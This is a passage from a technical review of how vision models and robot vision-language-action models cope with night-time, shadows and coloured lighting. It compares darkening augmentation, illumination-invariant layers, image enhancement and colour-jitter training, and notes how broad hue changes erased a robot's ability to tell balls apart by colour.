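Luo and colleagues also tried alternating the two stages, which is closer to standard adversarial training. This gave a night accuracy of 63.8%, compared with 65.9% for the two-stage version. They attribute the lower accuracy to the difficulty of balancing the two networks.

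### How much the search contributed

The table shows accuracy on CODaN's 2,500 night pictures for models trained with different kinds of darkening. Lengyel and colleagues built this ten-category dataset from three existing collections, including ExDark, which contains real low-light photographs.

| Darkening used in training | Accuracy at night |
|---|---|
| None | 53.3% |
| Fixed reduction in brightness | 58.0% |
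| Fixed gamma curve | 64.0% |
| Learned curve, without the search | 64.6% |
| Learned curve, with the search | 65.9% |

The full method gained 12.6 points over ordinary daytime training. A learned curve without the search gained 11.2 points, and the search added another 1.3. A single score on 2,500 pictures has a standard error of about one point. The comparison is more precise than that because every version was tested on the same pictures, but a gain of 1.3 points is still weak evidence that the search helps.

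The shape of the darkening curve mattered more. A gamma curve, which raises each pixel value to a fixed power, beat a plain reduction in brightness by 6 points. With a power of three, pixel values of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.729 and 0.027, so the ratio between them grows from 3 to 27. A plain reduction keeps the ratio at 3. Night photographs often combine a few bright patches with large dark areas, which may be why the gamma curve did better.

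Luo and colleagues did not test a gamma curve of random strength, which would be the most direct control for a random search. The version without the search is close to this control, because the program still draws the target brightness at random. Luo and colleagues also chose the strength of the two fixed methods after several trials and reported the best score, which may slightly overstate how well these methods work. Training on varied, plausible darkening accounts for most of the improvement, as random draws did in Wong and Kolter's indoor test on materials.

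The darkened pictures contain no headlights or lit windows. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real night changes a scene's content as well as its brightness, but they argue that this matters less if the features are similar. By one statistical measure, the distance between the features of day and night pictures fell from 0.020 to 0.014 after training, so about 70% of it remained.

### Features that ignore the strength of the light

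Lengyel and colleagues changed the network instead of the training pictures. They put a fixed calculation at its input that divides each change in brightness between neighbouring points by the local brightness:

$$W_x=\frac{E_x}{E}$$

E is the brightness at a point and E_x is how fast it changes from left to right. The full version combines similar terms for the vertical direction and for colour. Suppose a dark number on a sign has a brightness of 50 and the background has 150. The difference and the average are both 100, so the ratio is 1. If the light falls to a fifth, the values become 10 and 30, the difference and the average are both 20, and the ratio is still 1.

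Dividing by a small brightness also magnifies noise. To reduce this noise, the layer first smooths the picture by an amount learned during training. Too little smoothing leaves noise in the dark areas, and too much erases small details.

In Lengyel and colleagues' tests, this layer improved accuracy on night photographs from 48.3% to 59.7% and daytime accuracy by a percentage point. The tests did not involve a search. The layer's derivation assumes matte surfaces under a single, even light source, which a street at night does not have. The result suggests that the calculation helps even when its assumptions are only roughly true. The layer also discards some colour information, which the task may need.

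### Brightening the picture first

Low-light enhancement instead brightens each night picture before it goes to an unchanged daytime model, which seems attractive because it requires no retraining. Luo and colleagues compared six enhancement methods with the alternatives on CODaN and two sets of street photographs.

The street task is segmentation, as in Wong and Kolter's test on materials, but with categories such as road, car and person. The usual score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the categories. The table includes the best of the six enhancement methods in each column. Its last row gives the strongest method in Lengyel and colleagues' comparison, a method trained with night pictures.

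| Method | CODaN, accuracy | Nighttime Driving, mIoU | Dark Zurich, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daytime training | 53.3% | 34.3% | 30.6% |
| Best enhancement method | 58.7% | 32.7% | 28.3% |
| Layer that ignores light strength | 60.3% | 41.2% | 34.5% |
| Searched darkening | 65.9% | 44.9% | 40.2% |
| Training with night pictures | not tested | 49.4% | 42.5% |

Enhancement improved results on photographs of single objects but worsened every result on street scenes. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the complex light sources in street scenes. A method that brightens a dark pavement may also turn the glow around a street lamp into a large white patch. Designers of enhancement methods also usually aim for images that look good to people, which may not be the images on which a network performs best.

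Newer systems can train the enhancement together with the detector. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (Mishra and Lone, 2025), a small network chooses the brightness, gamma and sharpening for each picture. It learns from the detector's errors, so its training does not reward a pleasant picture that hides a sign. After experiments on separate parts of the system, however, Mishra and Lone attribute the gains to a pretrained vision-language model used for classification.

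Searched darkening did best of the methods that used no night pictures, and on Dark Zurich it came within 2.3 points of the method that used them. In a place-recognition test in Tokyo, it scored 90.4, against 90.5 for the best method with night pictures. But Luo and colleagues report the effect of removing the search only for CODaN, where the search added little, so the good street scores don't prove that it was necessary.

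The street tests are also small. Nighttime Driving has 50 pictures and Dark Zurich has 151, so a few unusual scenes can shift the averages. Four of the methods that Lengyel and colleagues list scored only 30% to 32% on Dark Zurich, even though they used night pictures.

### Training on photographs taken at night

These street scores come from networks that were already becoming outdated in 2023, and the scores of larger models trained on more varied photographs may drop less in the dark. More recent results still show a large gap when training includes no night pictures. Mishra and Lone collected about 10,000 night photographs in six districts of India, and 6,004 of them contain signs. They kept pictures with moderate glare and blur but removed those with no visible sign.

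A recent sign detector trained only on daytime pictures of Indian signs scored 5.3% on these night pictures. The score is mAP@50, which reflects both missed signs and false detections and accepts a detection if its box overlaps the true one enough. Classifiers given signs already cropped from the pictures did better, with a precision of 54% to 71% averaged over the classes. Adding night pictures to the training raised both detection and classification above 90%. The improvement persisted when Mishra and Lone used no more night pictures than daytime ones, so a larger dataset does not explain it.

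These numbers probably overstate the effect of night itself. Most of the pictures are video frames taken one second apart, so the same physical sign can appear in several. Mishra and Lone divided the pictures so that each part had a similar mix of sign types. If they did not also keep all the pictures of one sign in the same part, that sign could appear in both training and testing. A model trained on the added pictures also learns about the particular cameras and Indian streets in the test. Training on daytime pictures from the same routes and cameras would separate these effects from the effect of darkness.

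Night pictures are expensive to label because much of the scene is hard to see. ACDC, a well-known set of driving scenes in bad conditions, has only 1,006 night pictures, 400 of them for training, according to *NPSim* (2025). *NPSim* tries to make more by estimating the shapes and materials in a daytime picture and then tracing the light from artificial lamps through the scene. This could add effects that a darkening curve leaves out, such as a pool of light under a street lamp.

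Other methods need neither labelled night pictures nor a search. According to *QRetinex-Net* (2025), DAI-Net trains a detector on pairs of normal and artificially darkened pictures and rewards it for estimating the same albedo in both. *SIDA* (2025) adapts a daytime segmentation model with synthetic pictures of the new conditions. On ACDC's night scenes, it does better than PØDA, which scores 25.0%. PØDA is an earlier method that starts from a written description of the conditions. Its score is not directly comparable with those on Dark Zurich because the test pictures and the networks differ.

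A fair test of worst-case training would keep the network and the test pictures the same. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) comes close to this design. It fine-tunes copies of a daytime pedestrian detector on synthetic night pictures, on a mixture of synthetic and real ones, or on a full set of real ones, and tests them all on real night photographs. Adding one copy trained on random darkening and another trained on worst-case darkening would show how many real night pictures the worst-case search can replace.

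### Bright and dim photographs taken by day

The most relevant evidence for daylight comes from a different experiment by Robey and colleagues. They sorted real photographs by average pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Dark German signs averaged below 40 and bright ones above 170. The generator learned the change in brightness from unlabelled pictures of both kinds. They then trained the classifier on labelled dark signs and tested it on bright ones.

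They did the same with photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. The thesis includes similar experiments, although its house-number classifier was trained on bright pictures and tested on dark ones. The table gives the accuracy for each version. The random-draw column uses three draws per photograph for the paper and five for the thesis.

| Test | Ordinary training | Random draws | Highest-loss draws | Gradient search |
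|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, 2020 paper | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| German signs, thesis | 65.0% | 82.0% | 79.1% | 74.8% |
| House numbers, 2020 paper | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, thesis | 33.3% | 63.2% | 66.5% | 19.3% |

Training on randomly drawn changes of brightness beat ordinary training on these real photographs in all four tests, by 8 to 39 points. The gradient search gave inconsistent results. It did best by far on the German signs in the 2020 paper, but worse than random draws on the German signs in the thesis, which used only the ten most common types of sign. On house numbers in the thesis, it did worse than ordinary training.

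Robey suggests that a gradient search stays near its starting point, while random draws cover the whole range of brightness. The generator may also be part of the problem, because it learned to produce plausible pictures from typical style numbers. A search for high loss could reach unusual numbers that produce distorted pictures, and training on these pictures would teach the classifier little about real light.

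A separate experiment in the 2020 paper fits either explanation. On house numbers, increasing the gradient search from one step to ten lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%, while choosing among ten random sets of styles instead of using one raised it from 81.2% to 82.6%. But elsewhere the paper reports 52.2% for what appears to be the same ten-step search on the same test. Because this large difference is unexplained, the ranking of the methods is less certain than the general benefit of varied brightness.

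Average brightness is also only a rough guide to the light. A German sign may look dark because it is in shade, because the camera shortened the exposure for a bright sky behind it, or because the sign is mostly dark blue. Splitting the pictures by brightness can therefore change the mix of signs as well as the light. These experiments support training for differences in overall brightness by day, but they cannot show how well it works for each of shade, low sun and backlight.

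### Natural shade on signs

The closest outdoor measurement for cast shadows also uses shadows simulated in software. These shadows, from CURE-TSR, are vertical stripes like those in the earlier test of complete sign detectors. Robey trained a generator and several classifiers on signs with no shadow or the faintest shadow, then tested the classifiers on stronger shadows.

| Shadow strength | Ordinary training | One random draw | Gradient search |
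|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 87.9% | 87.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 82.5% | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| 5 (strongest) | 76.4% | 81.0% | 76.0% |

Random draws gained 4.6 points under the strongest shadows but lost about a point under weak ones. The gradient search helped slightly at intermediate strengths but not at the highest. This evidence suggests that random draws would not help a car that mostly encounters weak shadows. Regular stripes are also easier to learn than tree shade, whose outline differs on every sign.

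Zhong and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Hsiao and colleagues, who left many naturally dark or shaded signs out of their tests, do not report how their trained networks perform on natural shade, low sun or backlight. Liu and colleagues and Wong and Kolter tested their relighting methods on real photographs, but only indoors. These studies do not show whether training on worst-case shadows makes a sign classifier more reliable on an ordinary sunny road.

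Suitable photographs already exist in LISA and in GTSDB, a German set of complete road scenes. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) shows real shaded signs from both next to simulated shadows. A researcher could pick out the shaded signs in such datasets by hand and match each one with a sunlit sign of the same type and size. Testing networks that had ordinary, random-shadow and worst-case training on both groups of signs would measure the benefit directly, provided none of the test signs appeared in the training data.

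## When a model gains lighting robustness by ignoring colour

A robot arm told to pick up the red ball needs colour, which is also what a tinted lamp disturbs most. Watanabe and colleagues found that a common kind of training made such a robot almost immune to harmful lamps but left it unable to tell a red ball from a blue one.

The study covers vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written command and output the movements of a robot arm. Most of its experiments use a small model called SmolVLA.

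### One spotlight for every task

The attacker places a single spotlight near the robot, pointing at the centre of the workspace. The search varies the spotlight's intensity, height and beam width, and the hue, saturation and brightness of its colour. Each trial runs the simulated robot under one setting and scores how far the arm strays from its usual path, adding a bonus if the task fails. An optimiser uses earlier scores to choose promising new settings, for 300 trials in all.

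The chosen setting then stays the same for every test episode, so this is the weaker attacker that Montasser and colleagues analysed. The table shows the share of tasks SmolVLA completed in three simulated task sets, with 500 episodes per set under each kind of light. The last column comes from a separate test on grey images.

| Tasks | Training | Ordinary light | Random spotlights | Searched spotlight | Grey images |
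|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | No augmentation | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spatial | Broad colour changes | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Object | No augmentation | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Object | Broad colour changes | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| Long | No augmentation | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long | Broad colour changes | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

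Random spotlights caused most of the undefended model's drop in performance. On the spatial tasks they lowered its score by 66 points, from 81, so a badly placed lamp could make this robot fail without any attacker. The search made more difference to physical danger. On the long tasks, the arm strayed as much as 115.5 centimetres from its path with the search, compared with 61.6 centimetres under random spotlights. A larger model, OpenVLA, also fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on the spatial tasks.

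The defence randomly changes the colours of the training pictures. It rotates the hue by up to 180 degrees in either direction, multiplies saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and makes smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. After this training, the spotlights had little effect, and the only visible loss was 8 points on the long tasks in ordinary light.

Watanabe and colleagues do not say whether they repeated the search against the defended model. On the object tasks, that model did slightly better under the searched spotlight than under random ones, which suggests that the spotlight was chosen to attack the undefended model. A new search might find a setting that harms the defended model more.

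### What grey images can reveal

Watanabe and colleagues then removed all colour from the camera pictures. The defended model did about as well as before, while the undefended one failed almost every task. They conclude that the defended model had learned to discard colour and rely on shape and position.

The results on grey images alone don't prove that the defended model ignores colour. Only the defended model had trained on nearly grey pictures, which result from multiplying saturation by a number near zero. The undefended model also failed under most random spotlights, so it may fail on anything unfamiliar. The simulated tasks rarely require a choice between objects of the same shape, so a model that used colour when it was available and shape when it was not would also pass the grey test.

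### Red ball or blue ball

The stronger evidence comes from a real robot arm with two cameras. In one task, the robot put a single red ball into a black bin, which requires no choice of colour. In the other, it picked a red or blue ball of the same shape, as commanded. The researchers ran 40 trials of the first task and 80 of the second under each condition. They took candidate red, green and blue spotlights from the simulator and used the one that did the most harm on the real arm.

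The table includes a second robot model, π0.5, and a repaired form of training that leaves hue alone.

| Model | Training | One ball, ordinary light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, ordinary light | Two balls, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | No augmentation | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA | Broad colour changes | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA | Hue kept fixed | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
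| π0.5 | No augmentation | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5 | Broad colour changes | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| π0.5 | Hue kept fixed | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

Broad colour changes lowered SmolVLA's success in ordinary light by 30 points when there were two balls, far more than the margin of error of about 11 points on each score. With only one ball, the same changes look completely successful.

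The reported percentages imply that SmolVLA without augmentation picked the right ball 63 times and the wrong one twice. After training with broad colour changes, it picked the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what random choice would give. It could still find and lift a ball, but colour no longer influenced which one it chose.

The hue changes probably caused this. Rotating the hue by 120 degrees can turn the red ball blue and the blue ball green. The command still contains the word "red", and the demonstration still shows the arm reaching for the ball that now looks blue. Over many random rotations, the ball described as red appears in every colour. The two balls stay the same distance apart on the colour wheel, but the model evidently did not learn to use that.

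π0.5 provides no useful evidence on whether training erases colour, because it was already choosing at random without any augmentation (38 right balls and 35 wrong ones). Watanabe and colleagues suspect its original training. None of the three methods taught it the difference.

### A set that contains real changes of meaning

Broad hue changes make the perturbation set in the containment argument too large, because some of them change the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed the same problem with handwritten digits. They studied a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its answer for 87% of test digits if no pixel changed by more than 40% of the brightness range.

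They then looked for changes within that limit that turn one digit into another for a human reader. An automated method took an image of a digit, found the most similar training image of a different digit, and altered the original to look more like it. People also altered some images by hand. The classifier's guarantee made it ignore the strokes that changed the digit, and it agreed with human readers on 60% of the automated images and only 12% of the handmade ones. Human readers saw a different digit in 88% of the handmade images, so the share the classifier got right was about the same as the share that still showed the original digit.

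If a robot only ever handles one ball, rotating the hue doesn't change the correct answer, so a perturbation set that includes hue rotations is harmless. The same set is too large if the robot has to tell that ball from a second one by colour. A developer therefore can't judge a perturbation set without knowing the task.

### Keeping hue fixed

The repaired training, which Watanabe and colleagues call ChromaGuard, uses the same ranges for saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but never changes the hue, so a red ball may become pale, dark or garish but not blue. After this training, SmolVLA picked the right ball in 95.0% of trials in ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight. None of its failures in ordinary light involved the wrong ball.

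Watanabe and colleagues write this training as a minimum over a maximum, like the worst-case training of Mądry and colleagues. But finding the worst change for every picture would be too slow for such large models, so Watanabe and colleagues draw the changes uniformly at random. ChromaGuard is therefore random-lighting training, and its success does not show whether searching for the worst changes would have helped.

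Its success against coloured lamps is also a little surprising, because they change the hue of what they light and the training set contains no such change. Both cameras adjusted their white balance automatically, which may have removed part of the tint. Much of the harm may also come from brightness. With hue already held constant, success under the spotlight fell to 60.0% when the researchers stopped varying brightness too, whereas not varying saturation left it at 87.5%. However, not varying sharpness lowered it to 62.5% for no obvious reason, and each of these variants had only 40 trials. Narrower ranges of saturation and brightness lowered it to 45.0%.

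A harder test used red and pink objects, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which ChromaGuard varies during training. The robot succeeded in 82.5% of trials in ordinary light, against 65.0% without augmentation and 50.0% with broad colour changes. This suggests that training does not always make a robot ignore the properties it varies. One likely reason is that multiplying the saturation of a whole picture leaves the red object more saturated than the pink one. Under the spotlight, success fell to 72.5%, and in every failure the robot chose the wrong colour.

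No variant tested a small change of hue, and the one with narrower ranges also kept hue fixed. The software's default change is 18 degrees in either direction, which is too little to turn red into blue and might cover some coloured light while keeping the two colours distinct.

Other robot experiments follow this pattern less closely. In *ThinkingVLA* (2026), coloured LED light notably lowered every robot model's success on the two tasks that required picking out specific blocks. *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot arm on 200 demonstrations in white light and tested it under six other lights. Adding random colour changes raised the share of trials in which the arm reached the object from 19% to 35%, averaged over two tasks, but lowered the share in which it finished the task from 9% to 5%. In dim light, success at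 placing a plastic pear on a plate fell from 10 of 20 trials to 2.

Neither task required the arm to choose by colour, so the colour changes may have impaired something else. Jin and colleagues achieved a better finishing rate, 20%, by estimating the shapes and materials in ten demonstrations and rendering them under new light. However, they matched the new light to the six test lights, so the result does not show how well the method copes with unexpected light.

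### The same cost in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had found this loss of colour years earlier. Many networks are trained without labels to give similar descriptions to two altered copies of the same photograph. If the copies differ in colour, the network can match them most easily by leaving colour out. *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) found that stronger colour changes in training left less information about a picture's colours in the descriptions and made them work worse for recognising flowers and food.

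*Planckian Jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) replaces arbitrary colour changes with those that real lamps and daylight cause. It picks a random temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin, calculates the colour of light from a glowing body at that temperature, and scales the photograph's red, green and blue values to match. Low temperatures give the orange tint of a light bulb and high ones the blue tint of open shade, but none in this range turns a red flower blue.

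They then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on each one's descriptions. The table shows each classifier's accuracy. The networks in the first two columns learned from tiny photographs, and those in the last two learned from full-sized ones.

| Colour changes in training | Mixed objects, tiny | Flowers, tiny | Flowers, full size | Textures, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 59.9% | 30.0% | 93.2% | 71.4% |
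| Realistic light | 47.3% | 42.8% | 90.3% | 77.4% |
| Both networks joined | 63.5% | 51.7% | 94.0% | 80.5% |

On tiny photographs, arbitrary changes helped with mixed objects but hurt with flowers. On full-size photographs, where the shape of the petals is visible, they helped with flowers too. Losing colour therefore matters most when nothing else in the picture tells the objects apart, as with two balls of the same shape.

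Training on arbitrary colour changes also gave less protection against changes in the colour of the light. When Zini and colleagues simulated light of different temperatures on photographs of birds, fruit and vegetables, the network trained on realistic light kept nearly the same accuracy from 4,000 to 14,000 kelvin. The accuracy of the network trained on arbitrary changes fell as the light moved away from white. The test favours the first network, which had trained on the same kind of simulated light, but it shows that a model can lose colour information without becoming fully robust to coloured light.

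Joining the two descriptions gave the best result in every column. Little of the gain comes from the joined description being twice as long, since joining two networks that had both trained on arbitrary changes reached only 73.5% on textures. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2020) does something similar within one network, keeping features that depend on colour separate from those that don't. *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023) instead applies each learned filter in several hues and records which hue matched, so what the network learns from red flowers also helps with yellow ones.

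### Keeping a record of the light

The network that Zhu and colleagues trained in a rendered house applies the same idea to light. Its description splits only in the last layer, where seven eighths of it represents the place and one eighth represents the lighting. Each part has its own loss, and training minimises the sum of the two.

Keeping this record of the light slightly improved object recognition and raised the network's accuracy at identifying the type of lighting in dark photographs from 50.1% to 52.8%. With ordinary training, a simple classifier could identify the lighting from the middle layers, but its accuracy fell by nearly half in the last layer. The share given to light matters, because giving it half of the description lowered object accuracy to 19.4%, below the 20.2% of ordinary training.

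When simple edits replaced ray tracing, the split description brought almost no gain. Zhu and colleagues report that overall accuracy was also lower, at about 18% after training on edited pictures of the house. But they label this test "small ImageNet", a name they use elsewhere for a version with only 50 training photographs per category, so the lower scores may come from the smaller training set. The edits were also more useful when the network learned from object labels. The split network then scored 43.5% and the ordinary one 42.3%, a gain well outside the variation between runs. The case for ray tracing is therefore plausible but not settled. Zhu and colleagues also did not test their networks against an attack or on a task that depends on colour.

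### Testing for what the training erased

Any lighting defence can be tested with pairs of objects that, like the two balls, differ only in a property that the training varied. A developer can compare the model's performance on these pairs in ordinary light before and after training. The developer should count confusions within a pair separately from other failures. A robot with no sense of colour would score up to 50%, so a success rate of 48.8% does not show partial competence.

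Accuracy on ordinary test images is a poor guide to whether a model still uses colour. Most traffic signs differ in shape or print as well as colour, so a sign classifier could ignore colour and still score well. The grey test is an easy first check, because a large drop in accuracy shows that the model still depends on colour. A small drop is inconclusive, so the developer then needs to run the test with pairs.

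The same reasoning applies to shading and shadows, which carry information about shape and depth. *Monocular Normal Estimation via Shading Sequence Estimation* (2026) converts a photograph to grey before estimating which way each surface faces, deliberately discarding colour and relying on shading. In *DreamTexture* (2025), which reconstructs 3D shapes from single pictures, an outline with plain shading gave more accurate shapes than an outline alone or a textured surface. Training such a system to ignore shading would remove information it needs to recover shape.

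Cast shadows can be just as useful. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes and gave the images to a network that estimates distance. The network treated both objects as flat road until the researchers drew a shadow beneath each one, then detected them as obstacles. Removing all colour from the street scenes hardly changed its accuracy. These are a few examples with one older network, but they suggest that a driving model trained to ignore dark patches on the road could become worse at detecting the objects that cast them.

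A standard classification test would probably miss this loss. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) tested 20 vision models on six depth cues, including the match between shadows and the objects that cast them. Models that scored well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well, but cue scores were only weakly related to ImageNet accuracy. None of these studies trained a model on adversarial shadows and then measured how well it estimated depth, so the loss remains a prediction.

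Some current models are already poor at working out where a shadow should fall, so they have little of this skill to lose. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 vision-language models could tell if an object's shadow pointed left, right or down. The best model was right 88.6% of the time when the shadow was visible. When the shadow was removed and the models had to say where it should fall, the best score was 50.8%. People scored 85.7%, and guessing would score 33.3%. Most of the models also did little better than chance at choosing which of two pictures had a shadow in the right direction. Training models to resist shadows could still damage their ability to tell which way a visible shadow points.
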